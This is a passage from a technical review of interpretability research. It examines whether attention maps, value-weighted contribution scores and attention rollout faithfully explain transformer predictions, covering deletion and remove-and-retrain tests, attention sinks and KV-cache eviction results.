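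$$\frac{dy}{dx_t} = \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\right|_{\alpha\ \text{fixed}} + \sum_s \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_s}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_t}$$

Jain and Wallace computed gradients with attention held fixed, which omits any effect a word has by changing the attention weights. The mean correlations between these gradients and attention were modest, from 0.08 to 0.47. Deleting a word includes the omitted effect and gave similar results, so the omission does not explain the weak agreement.

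Jain and Wallace concede that noise from the many irrelevant words in a text may lower the correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects. But noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out effects, which was on average more than 0.2 higher. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects rose by about 0.375 on average. They suspect that the LSTM is the cause, since the vector at each position also contains information from other words. Transformers also mix information between positions, so they may have the same problem, though these figures may not apply to them.

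In a second, more disputed set of experiments, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained models, or searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the prediction. They found such weights for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was essentially the same. They concluded that a map cannot explain a prediction if a very different map would have led to the same prediction.

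Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected this second argument. The parameters that compute a model's attention weights are learned together with the rest of the network, so swapping in other weights one text at a time does not show that any model would have learned to produce them. They also hold that attention can be one explanation among several.

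Their experiments also tested whether the model needs attention at all, which is still a useful check. They trained the same models with uniform attention and compared F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy. The score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on telling baseball posts from hockey posts, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on detecting diabetes from discharge summaries. Jain and Wallace's lowest leave-one-out correlation, 0.05, came from the sports task, so it is weak evidence about attention in models that depend on it. But on the diabetes task, where attention clearly helped, the correlations were still only 0.38 and 0.44.

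Wiegreffe and Pinter also imposed the trained LSTM's attention weights on a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. On detecting types of anaemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). The experiment shows that learned attention often picks out words that are informative for the task, but only an intervention on the LSTM can test whether it relied on those words in a particular text.

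Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test that is easier for attention weights to pass than deleting words from the text. They removed vectors at the attention layer by setting a weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to one. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. This tests only whether the weights rank the layer's own inputs correctly, and leaves aside what earlier layers mixed into those inputs.

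Removing the vector with the most attention nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often tiny, even when the two attention weights differed by as much as 0.4. In the models with two levels of attention, first over words and then over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84.2% to 89.6% of test cases, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundant evidence, since any one of several sentences may be enough to identify the topic.

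They therefore removed vectors one at a time, highest ranked first, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking needs fewer removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight often did better. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed context into their word vectors, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of the test cases.

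There is a simple reason to expect this. The layer's output is $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$. If $g$ is the gradient of the decision score with respect to that output, then removing vector $i$ changes the score by roughly

$$\alpha_i\,(g\cdot h_i)$$

apart from the effect of the rescaling. Attention gives only the first factor and the gradient with respect to the weight gives only the second. Ranking by their product often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. Corrections that weight a map by value vectors also try to supply some of what $\alpha_i$ leaves out.

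### Tests on transformers

Later work on transformers has not settled the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews it, finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and cites work suggesting that attention's usefulness as an explanation depends heavily on the task. The uneven results of averaged attention in the *ContextCite* experiments are consistent with this.

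*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) makes a stronger claim for a corrected map. It computes "efficient attention", which isolates the effective part of the attention matrix, and reports that this gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output on language tasks that require context. But the paper limits the claim to tasks and models in which attention plays an explanatory role, so it doesn't justify trusting raw maps in general.

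Schinagl and colleagues used 50,000 images to test three maps built from attention and gradients on vision transformers. For ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the maps had deletion scores of 0.160 to 0.167, where lower is better. They beat Integrated Gradients (0.186) but not a method that removes sets of tokens and measures the effect on the output (0.142). For ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, only one of the three beat Integrated Gradients, scoring 0.1887 against 0.1897. The order of methods can therefore change between two closely related models. None of the three is a raw attention map, so the comparison does not show how much they improve on one.

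### Damage that is not lost evidence

All of these tests assume that the answer changes because the model has lost evidence. It may also change because the damaged input is unlike the model's training data, which is known as the off-distribution problem. Suppose that deleting "excellent" from a review lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.30 because the model relied on that word, while deleting "the" removes no evidence but lowers the probability by 0.35 because it breaks the grammar. Leave-one-out deletion then ranks "the" above "excellent". The off-distribution effect wouldn't change the ranking if it were the same for every deletion, but there is no reason to expect that.

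The problem grows along a deletion curve, because each removal damages the input further. It can also give the wrong maps good scores. Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores, and they warn that training it pixel by pixel could teach it to exploit weaknesses of the classifier instead of finding what the classifier uses. To discourage this, they remove larger regions, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks. They also average their results over black, grey and blurred replacements, which makes the results depend less on one arbitrary choice but doesn't help if all three replacements disrupt the model. Han and Kim's control region deals with the damage more directly.

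Another proposal, *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), adds a scaled-down copy of the map to the image instead of removing anything, repeats this several times and records how fast accuracy falls. The images stay close to real ones. Across the models and datasets tested, only the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it consistently beat random noise. However, for a small step the gradient is by definition the direction in which the output changes fastest, so a test that moves the image along the map favours gradients. An attention map has no sign and does not show in which direction a pixel should change, so we would learn very little about it from this test.

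### Retraining after removal

If the problem is that the model has never seen damaged inputs, one can train a new one on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every image, trains a new model on the result and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels carried information that the new model could not find elsewhere. On artificial data built to test the method, accuracy fell only when the removals reached the informative features, at 75% removal.

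Retraining takes a lot of computation. The original protocol trains five models for every combination of attribution method and removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) trained only three, but with eight methods and five levels that still came to 120 training runs. This was too much for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, so the researchers used the much smaller CIFAR-10. Retraining a large language model this many times is infeasible.

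ROAR also doesn't test the model that the map describes. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR scores a series of new models, so its results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original model uses. Nielsen and colleagues raise the same objection. It is serious for attention maps because a model retrained without its usual sink token could move the sink to another token and perform just as well. The experimenter would conclude that the sink token did not matter, although the original model might fail without it.

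Redundant pixels can also make the test misleading, because accuracy may not drop until every copy of the evidence is gone. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop for three of the methods, including Integrated Gradients, until 70% of the pixels were missing. The same experiment pointed to a bias towards smooth maps. The researchers suspected that two rival methods scored slightly better than their own only because the rivals' maps were smoother, and when they blurred their own map, its score became similar. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that fills in missing pixels instead of retraining.

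A plausible explanation is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Deletion guided by a scattered map removes single pixels but leaves their similar neighbours in place, while deletion guided by a smooth map removes whole patches. Many corrections to the maps of vision transformers remove specks and leave smoother maps, which could improve their scores without making them more faithful. A sensible control would be to blur the raw map by a similar amount before scoring it.

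### Removing the least important parts first

The order of removal also matters. Removal can start with the parts that a map ranks lowest, in which case a good map keeps the answer intact for as long as possible. After the lowest $N-k$ parts are gone, the top $k$ remain, so this produces the insertion curve in reverse. One might expect a map that does well in one direction to do well in the other.

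Nielsen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They compared six attribution methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing or inserting 5% of the pixels at a time up to 45%. On a standard network, Integrated Gradients came first by deletion and last by insertion, while Grad-CAM, which usually gives smooth maps, came last by deletion and first by insertion. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings works out at −0.83 for this network, and −0.89 and −0.71 for two others built to withstand noise.

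Nielsen and colleagues blame the off-distribution problem and doubt that either metric is reliable. Their design suggests a more specific reason. The deletion test only used images with at least 55% of their pixels intact, and the insertion test only those with at most 45%. A few scattered grey pixels may be enough to upset a classifier that sees an almost complete image, so the deletion test favours maps with scattered peaks. In an almost blank image, scattered pixels form no recognisable shape, so the insertion test favours maps that restore a connected patch.

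Reversals also occur in transformers, though milder ones. Schinagl and colleagues removed regions from images in both orders and measured the average accuracy of ViT-B/32 along the way:

| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional Attention | 0.242 | 0.678 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.251 | 0.704 |

Bidirectional Attention, one of the maps built from attention and gradients, wins in the left column and loses in the right one. Metric-Driven Attributions moves from seventh place to third among all ten methods. If a corrected attention map beats the raw one in only one direction, either the answer depends more on the corrected map's top tokens, or those tokens do more to preserve the answer by themselves.

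### A map restricted to the diseased region

Checking a deletion test requires a map that is known to be good. Geiger and colleagues tried to construct such maps for oesophageal pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, using datasets that include outlines of the diseased region. They took an Integrated Gradients map for each image and set every score outside the outline to zero. If the outline marks everything relevant, the restricted map contains no false attributions, and a deletion test should give it one of the lowest curves.

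According to the main text, it did not do so on any of the three datasets. According to the appendix, which is milder, the restricted map's curve was not consistently among the lowest, particularly when the test removed the top-ranked pixels. The results also depended on whether the removed pixels were replaced with the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, or the average of healthy training images.

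One possible reason is that the classifiers used information outside the outline. For example, an X-ray classifier might recognise a collapsed lung partly by the tube doctors insert to treat it. The unrestricted maps placed on average 85% of their total score outside the outline for the pressure recordings, 92% for the X-rays and 65% for the brain scans, so the restriction discarded most of the score. If even part of that reflected what the classifier used, the restricted map deserved its worse deletion score. Ties may also have worsened the result, because all pixels outside the outline score zero and are removed in arbitrary order once the outlined ones are gone.

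The other possibility is that deletion damages the input, since these classifiers detect subtle patterns that any replacement easily distorts. Geiger and colleagues say that their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and they decline to use deletion tests as a measure of medically meaningful attribution. That is reasonable for their purpose of finding maps that point doctors to the disease. But experts' outlines test whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the classifier, so the result doesn't show whether deletion measures what the classifier uses.

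Images in which the location of the evidence is known could help to decide between them. For a different experiment, Geiger and colleagues implanted tumour-shaped objects into a random half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them. Because the choice was random, nothing outside the object helps to predict the label. The original scans exist, so an experimenter can replace the object with the original healthy tissue, which removes the evidence and leaves a realistic image. If a map restricted to the object got a poor deletion curve with ordinary replacements such as the mean, but a good one with the original tissue, damage from the ordinary replacements would be the likely cause of the poor curve.

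## Do maps weighted by value vectors predict the effect of removing tokens?

Deleting a word from the input measures the effect of everything the model does with that word. A map weighted by value vectors estimates only how much each token adds to the output of an attention head, so the natural test is to remove tokens inside the heads. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed such a map without running this test, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran it for theirs. The results support their map for ordinary tokens, but the implications for attention sinks depend on what one thinks a sink is for.

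### Weighting by length

Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based analysis scores each token by the length of its weighted vector. It ranks tokens differently from raw attention only if the projected value vectors vary in length. In BERT, on 992 Wikipedia passages, the standard deviation of these lengths within a head averaged 22% of their mean. Length was almost unrelated to attention for ordinary words (rank correlation −0.06), but for the separator token the correlation was −0.69, so its value vector tends to be shortest where it gets the most attention. Rare words had longer value vectors than common ones (correlation 0.75 between length and frequency rank), but attention was almost unrelated to frequency rank (0.06).

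Kobayashi and colleagues compared norm-based scores with raw attention in a transformer they trained to translate German into English. They matched each English word with the highest-scoring German word and checked the pairs against a reference set of word alignments. When the English word was the one the model was currently reading, the error rate in the best layer fell from 29.8 with raw attention to 25.0 with norm-based scores. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. For the English word the model was about to write, norm-based scores still had a lower error rate than raw attention (41.4 against 47.7), but the heads with the longest weighted vectors tended to give worse alignments than the others.

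Agreement with reference alignments measures plausibility. The German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a bank, and a model may need the word "Geld" (money) elsewhere in the sentence to choose. A faithful map would then highlight "Geld" as well as "Bank", and if it ranked "Geld" first, the alignment test would count that as an error. The paper's closest thing to causal evidence is an earlier finding it cites that changing the amount of attention on the separator does not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words. This fits the separator's low norm-based scores but does not test how the method ranks other tokens.

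### Adding direction

Length ignores cancellation. The contribution weight of Cunningham and Muça Cirone, the product of attention weight, relative length and cosine, takes it into account. They derive it by projecting each weighted vector onto the head's output $o_i$ and dividing by the squared length of that output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2}$$

This equals the product of the three factors because a dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The weights in a row add up to one, since the weighted vectors add up to the output:

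$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \frac{\langle o_i, o_i\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = 1$$

A made-up attention head with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how the scores differ. Its output, the sum of the weighted vectors, is (1, 0).

| Token | Attention | Projected value vector | Weighted vector | Norm-based score | Contribution weight |
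|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (sink) | 0.6 | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | 0.60 | −0.6 |
| a | 0.2 | (5, 5) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.2 | (3, −5) | (0.6, −1) | 1.17 | 0.6 |

Raw attention ranks the sink first and does not distinguish a from b. The norm-based score rates b almost twice as high as the sink, but their contribution weights are equal in size and opposite in sign because much of b's vector cancels against a's.

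Cunningham and Muça Cirone define a second version for a whole layer, which they use in their experiments. It projects each head's weighted vectors onto the sum of all the heads' outputs. The resulting weights add up to one across all heads and tokens, so a head with a tiny output gets only a small share.

They also measured which factor explains most of the variation in contribution weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention alone explained 45% of the variance, attention times length 58%, and attention times cosine 83%. For the first token, attention explained only 8%, while length times cosine explained 73%. The contribution weight is defined as the product of these three factors, so the percentages show what makes the score vary. Testing whether the score matches what the model uses requires an intervention.

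### The removal experiment

The experiment compares four scores: raw attention, attention times the length of the projected value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. For every head, Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged each token's score over the query positions that can attend to it. They then zeroed the highest- or lowest-scoring fraction of projected value vectors in each layer, let the effect carry through to later layers, and recorded the change in perplexity. Removing the highest-scoring vectors tests comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scoring ones tests sufficiency.

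Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran this test on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Contribution weights did best in both directions, at every removal rate and for every model. Raw attention did worst. Weighting by length helped, dividing by the output's length helped slightly more, and adding direction helped most. They present these results as curves, which show the order of the scores but not the exact margins.

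The order was much the same on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, except in DeepSeek-7B when the top-ranked vectors were removed. It was less consistent when one threshold covered all layers instead of each layer having its own. The curves for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B then became erratic, and contribution weights led by a smaller margin, though they still led in most conditions. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also measured accuracy on question-answering and language tasks, including MMLU, BoolQ and Winogrande, while removing the lowest-ranked vectors. They could remove more vectors before accuracy fell when they ranked them by contribution weights.

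In all these tests they never removed the sinks, which they identified as tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the start token. This makes the comparison stricter. Contribution weights still beat raw attention, so their advantage here cannot come merely from ranking the sinks lower.

However, part of the advantage over raw attention may come from weighting the heads. With one threshold per layer, the vectors from all of the layer's heads are ranked together. Raw attention sums to one in every head, so the most attended token in a head that contributes little can rank as high as the one in a head that contributes a lot. The other three scores avoid this because they include the size of the vectors. A fairer baseline would add head weights to raw attention too. The gain from adding direction doesn't have this problem, because the two scores being compared both include vector size.

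Dividing by the length of the layer's output cannot change the order of heads and tokens for a given query, because they all share that output. It can only change how much each query counts in the average over queries. The small gain from dividing therefore also needs a different explanation from the paper's, which attributes it to each head's relative influence on the layer.

### When the sinks can be removed

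Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ran a variant that did not protect the sinks from removal. When they removed the vectors that raw attention ranked highest, the models collapsed immediately. Removing vectors by contribution weight caused a much smoother decline. They conclude that attention "erroneously" identifies sinks as the most critical tokens.

The result could equally support the opposite conclusion, because raw attention scored better on comprehensiveness, which is higher when removing the top-ranked tokens does more damage. If removing a token breaks the model, it seems right to rank that token first. Calling the ranking wrong requires assuming that whatever a sink supplies is not the kind of importance the map should show.

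Removing the lowest-ranked tokens first supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B relies on several sinks, and it deteriorated early because most of the scores ranked some of them among the unimportant tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat this as an exception due to the model's architecture, but by the definition of sufficiency it is a mistake in the scores.

Another of their experiments shows that the sink's value vector affects the model's predictions. In layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, they multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 and measured perplexity on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell. If the first token only absorbed surplus attention, shrinking its already short value vector should have made little difference.

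Their explanation is that sinks suppress information. The first token's value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), while the others point slightly the same way (about 0.2). Many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens would therefore add up to a drift in the shared direction, and the sink's vector subtracts from it. If $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the sink, they approximate the length of a head's output by

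$$\|o_i\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\|\tilde v_s\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other tokens' weighted average vector and $\gamma$ is its dot product with the sink's vector $\tilde v_s$. When $\gamma$ is negative, the output is shortest at some $\alpha$ below 1. Suppose that $\kappa$ is 1, the sink's vector has length 0.2 and the cosine is −0.2, so that $\gamma = -0.04$. The output then has length 0.2 when the sink takes all the attention and reaches its minimum of 0.185 when the sink takes 93%. In this example nearly all the suppression comes from the shortness of the sink's vector, and its direction adds little. In the real head that the paper plots, the minimum lies well below 1, so direction may matter more there.

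The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the model needs the vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show that when the sink's vector is zero, weak head outputs fall within the range of directions that covers 90% of the other tokens' vectors. But a sum of such vectors with positive weights will usually stay within that range, so geometry largely explains the result. Shrinking the vector also removes its whole contribution, whatever its direction. Rotating the vector while keeping its length would better test whether the model needs it for its direction.

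### The first token's share

The paper's appendix gives the average weight on the first token for three LLaMA models:

| Score | LLaMA-1B | LLaMA-3B | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Attention times value length | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The columns for the 3B and 8B models are identical to three decimal places. Models this different in size are very unlikely to agree on all three averages, so one column is probably a copying error. A neighbouring table, on how widely each model spreads its attention, gives the two models different values in most columns. Until someone corrects the figures, one of the columns should not count as evidence.

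The table supports the claim that both corrections lower the first token's weight, but not that adding direction always lowers it further. According to the accompanying text, contribution weights reduce the first token's share more than weighting by length does in all the models. On the 1B model, however, the score is 0.243 with contribution weights and 0.147 with length weighting. The two scores are also not strictly comparable, because contribution weights are shares of the output, whereas attention times length depends on the scale of the value vectors.

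By Cunningham and Muça Cirone's own measure, the first token still contributes 0.142, about ten times an equal share, although they write that the map shows sinks contributing very little. If every query divided its weight equally among the tokens it can attend to, the first token would get an average of about 0.013 in a text of 512 tokens. The table also averages signed values, so positive contributions in some heads can cancel negative ones in others, and the first token's typical influence may be larger than its average suggests.

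### Needed as a constant

A model can depend on a token that gives it no information about the input. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a start token at the beginning of every text can attend only to itself. Its value vector is therefore the same whatever text follows. Only the amount of attention each later token gives it can vary.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found an early sign that models use sinks as constants. They studied the few extremely large hidden values on sink tokens, which Owen and colleagues later set to zero or to their mean in a wider range of models. In LLaMA2-13B, setting these values to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their mean left it at 4.88. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary values did no harm. Sun and colleagues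 conclude that the large values act as fixed biases, constants that the model adds whatever the input. However, the hidden vector also determines a token's key, so their intervention changes how much attention the token attracts as well as what it supplies.

大橋 (Ohashi), 木谷 and colleagues (2026) directly tested the sink's contribution to the attention output in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈* ("The attention sink interpreted as a bias term"), a Japanese conference paper published without peer review. They computed the first token's average weighted vector in each layer from 100 texts. On 100 other texts, they replaced the actual vector at every position with that average. For comparison, they also removed the actual vector without replacing it. The table gives the change in perplexity when they made each change in all layers and in only the middle 40%.

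| Model | Original perplexity | Constant, all layers | Deletion, all layers | Constant, middle layers | Deletion, middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.94 | +0.16 | +2.38 | 0.00 | +0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.00 | +0.28 | +1.75 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.44 | +7.31 | +4.94 | 0.00 | +0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.25 | +2.31 | +1.31 | +0.19 | +0.56 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.81 | +6.81 | +58.19 | +1.38 | +93.19 |

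In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, a constant can replace the sink with little loss. In Pythia-6.9B, the constant prevents most of the damage that deletion causes, but performance is still 6.81 points worse. In both Qwen models, replacing the sink in all layers does more damage than deleting it. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because some models, including Qwen2.5 and Pythia, have explicit bias terms in their attention layers. But Qwen3-8B has none and did worst under replacement, and they acknowledge that the Qwen results need another explanation.

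Results are more consistent in the middle layers, where the constant does better than deletion in all five models and does no damage in three. Most of the damage in Qwen3-8B comes from the earliest 30% of layers, where replacement alone adds 6.19 points. This is possibly because the method also replaces the vector at the first position, where the token attends only to itself. Doing so may disturb the sink while it is still forming. Leaving the first position unchanged would show whether that is the cause.

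In most layers of the original models, the sink's weighted vector was 0.2 to 0.5 times as long as the combined vector of all the other tokens. It pointed in nearly the same direction everywhere, and the part that varied made up roughly 1% to 10% of its squared length. For ordinary tokens, the varying part made up nearly all of the squared length. So the sink contributes substantially in these models, but its contribution hardly depends on the text.

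An older experiment suggests that almost any tokens can fill the first positions without much effect on perplexity. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports that dropping the opening tokens of a long book from Llama-2-13B's memory raised perplexity to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens brought it down to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60.

Some sinks may vary with the text. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found the same extreme values on the first full stop or line break of a text, and a full stop can attend to the words before it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts two accounts of sinks, as null positions or as staging areas where the model stores information for later. A later sink could store information about the text before it, which a fixed start token cannot do because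 no text precedes it.

Some researchers have deliberately put information into sinks. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports consistent gains from doing so in models that process several types of input, and *BOS Summary* (2026) examines what a first token can be made to carry. These experiments show that a model can use information placed in a sink, but not that the unmodified model had stored any there.

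Vision transformers are a useful comparison because their tokens attend in both directions and nothing forces a sink to be constant. Fesser and colleagues studied sinks that broadcast a shared vector. Replacing that vector with its average, or with the sink's vector from another image, changed the model's final representations much less than inserting an ordinary token's vector. Deleting the contribution changed them substantially, so the model depended on these sinks, but mostly for a contribution that was the same on every image.

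It is still unclear why language models need the constant. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, propose that sinks give the model a fixed reference point, like the origin on a map, for organising its other representations. A simpler explanation is that surplus attention from the softmax has to go somewhere, but models given a substitute do not always stop relying on the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which every head had an extra learnable option to absorb attention, yet the first token remained a sink in several heads. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, a small model trained with a built-in null token, whose key and value were zero, still did best with several opening tokens in memory. A model trained with a learnable start token needed only that token. These results suggest that the constant is useful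 for more than absorbing attention.

The collapse in the removal experiment is therefore compatible with both readings. Raw attention gives a high rank to a token that the model needs in order to work. But moving a constant sink down the ranking is still right if the map is supposed to show which words of this particular text shaped the prediction. The removal test cannot justify that move, because zeroing a vector removes the constant along with any information, whereas mean ablation would keep the constant.

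### A test that favours the score

The removal experiment has a further limitation, which also affects ordinary tokens. Setting token $j$'s projected value vector to zero changes the head's output by exactly $-\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$. The norm-based score is the length of that change, and the contribution weight is the fraction of the output that it takes away along the output's own direction. This holds for groups too. If $o_i'$ is the output after zeroing all the vectors in a set $S$, then

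$$\frac{\langle o_i, o_i'\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = 1 - \sum_{j\in S} c_{ij}$$

Removing the vectors with the smallest absolute contribution weights therefore changes the layer's output little along its original direction, simply by arithmetic. The experiment averages scores over queries, which makes the match less exact, but the scores are still computed from the quantities that the intervention sets to zero. Raw attention contains no information about those vectors, so it starts at a disadvantage.

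The result is still informative, because the arithmetic covers only one layer, while perplexity also depends on the layers after it. Norm-based scores measure the size of the change just as exactly, yet they did worse. The experiment shows that preserving a layer's output along its own direction is a good way to preserve the model's predictions, which helps in deciding what to leave out of a computation. It is weaker evidence about which tokens the model uses, because removing them differently could favour a different score.

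Hiding a token from the softmax, which makes the remaining attention weights grow, is one such way. Research on saving memory has worked out the consequences, because a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and has to discard some of them when space runs out. *DropKV* (2026) and *PeekKV* (2026) both derive the exact change in a head's output when it loses token $j$:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\,(o_i - \tilde v_j)$$

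The effect of hiding a token depends on how far its value vector lies from the output, rather than from zero. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) states that a token matters only if it gets a non-negligible share of attention and its value differs meaningfully from the current output. If a sink's value vector is already zero, zeroing it has no effect, but hiding the sink can change the output greatly.

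The invented head from earlier shows the difference. The table gives the length of the change in output under both operations.

| Token | Value vector set to zero | Token hidden, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| s (sink) | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| a | 1.41 | 1.60 |
| b | 1.17 | 1.35 |

Zeroing ranks the sink as the least important token, matching the norm-based score, while hiding ranks it as the most important, matching raw attention. Under both operations, a matters more than b, which raw attention does not show.

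Real models also respond differently to removing a token's contribution and removing the token itself. For vision sinks with value vectors near zero, Fesser and colleagues found that zeroing the vector changed little, while removing the attention to it was much more disruptive. The difference is more extreme in Llama-2-7B. Ohashi and colleagues deleted the first token's contribution in all layers, which raised perplexity by only 1.75. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports a perplexity of 3,360 when the opening tokens were dropped from memory, compared with 9.59 when the first four stayed. The two studies used different texts, and the second dropped many more tokens as the text went on, but the gap is far too large for the choice of text to explain.

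The work on memory also offers some independent support for including value vectors. *CAOTE* (2025) shows that including them can change which token is best to discard. *MomentKV* (2026) separates the error from discarding tokens into the amount of attention lost and the difference between what the discarded and remaining tokens supply. In LLaMA-3-8B, the second factor dominated. The discarded tokens' combined vector was nearly at right angles to that of the remaining tokens, and the average error exceeded 20% of the output. Direction therefore also matters when tokens are discarded, though these are errors in the heads' outputs, not the model's answers.

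Hiding tokens would also be a biased test, because it would favour a score computed from the formula for $\Delta_j$. An independent check needs an intervention that uses different arithmetic from all the competing scores. The experimenter could replace one input word at a time with another that fits the context, leave the model's internals alone, and record how much the log-probability of the original answer falls. The scores compared would include contribution weights, raw attention with the sinks dropped, and the score based on $\Delta_j$, all summed over heads and layers by the same rule. If contribution weights still agreed best with the measured effects, the choice of removal method could no longer explain their success.

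## Do maps traced through all layers agree with ablation?

Value vectors help show what a token adds within one layer, but they do not undo the mixing of tokens in earlier layers, which was Abnar and Zuidema's objection to raw attention. Suppose an early layer of a review classifier copies information about "dull" into the vector at "film", and the last layer attends mostly to "film". The last layer's map then highlights "film", although the evidence came from "dull".

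Tracing methods chain the layers' attention maps together to score each input token. Deleting tokens also gives a score for each one, so researchers can compare the two directly. The better tracing methods agree with deletion more closely than raw attention does, but their ranking depends on how researchers delete the tokens. Most of the evidence comes from BERT and similar encoders, an older kind of model whose tokens attend in both directions.

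### Rollout and flow

Attention rollout treats an attention weight as the share of a position's information that comes from another position. It assumes that the residual connection, which bypasses the heads, contributes as much as attention does, so it averages each layer's map $A^l$ (the mean over heads) with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token attends only to itself. It then multiplies the layers together:

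$$\hat A^l = 0.5A^l + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat A^L \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^1$$

Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input token to a final position, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose an invented model has two layers and three tokens: two words, a and b, and a classification token, c. The classifier uses c's final vector, so only c's row matters in the second layer.

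| Query | Attention to c, a, b | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, c | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, a | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, b | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Layer 2, c | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |

Word a reaches the final vector through c, through its own position and through b, so its rollout score is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.29$. The same sum gives 0.22 for b and 0.49 for c. The raw map of layer 2 gives b three times as much attention as a, but rollout ranks a above b because b's vector already contained so much of a.

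This result depends on the equal split. If attention supplied only 20% of each layer's output and the residual connection 80%, the scores would be 0.09 for a and 0.13 for b, and b would lead again. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the split in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), a follow-up to their norm-based analysis, by comparing vector lengths. In BERT-type models, the share from other positions was considerably below half.

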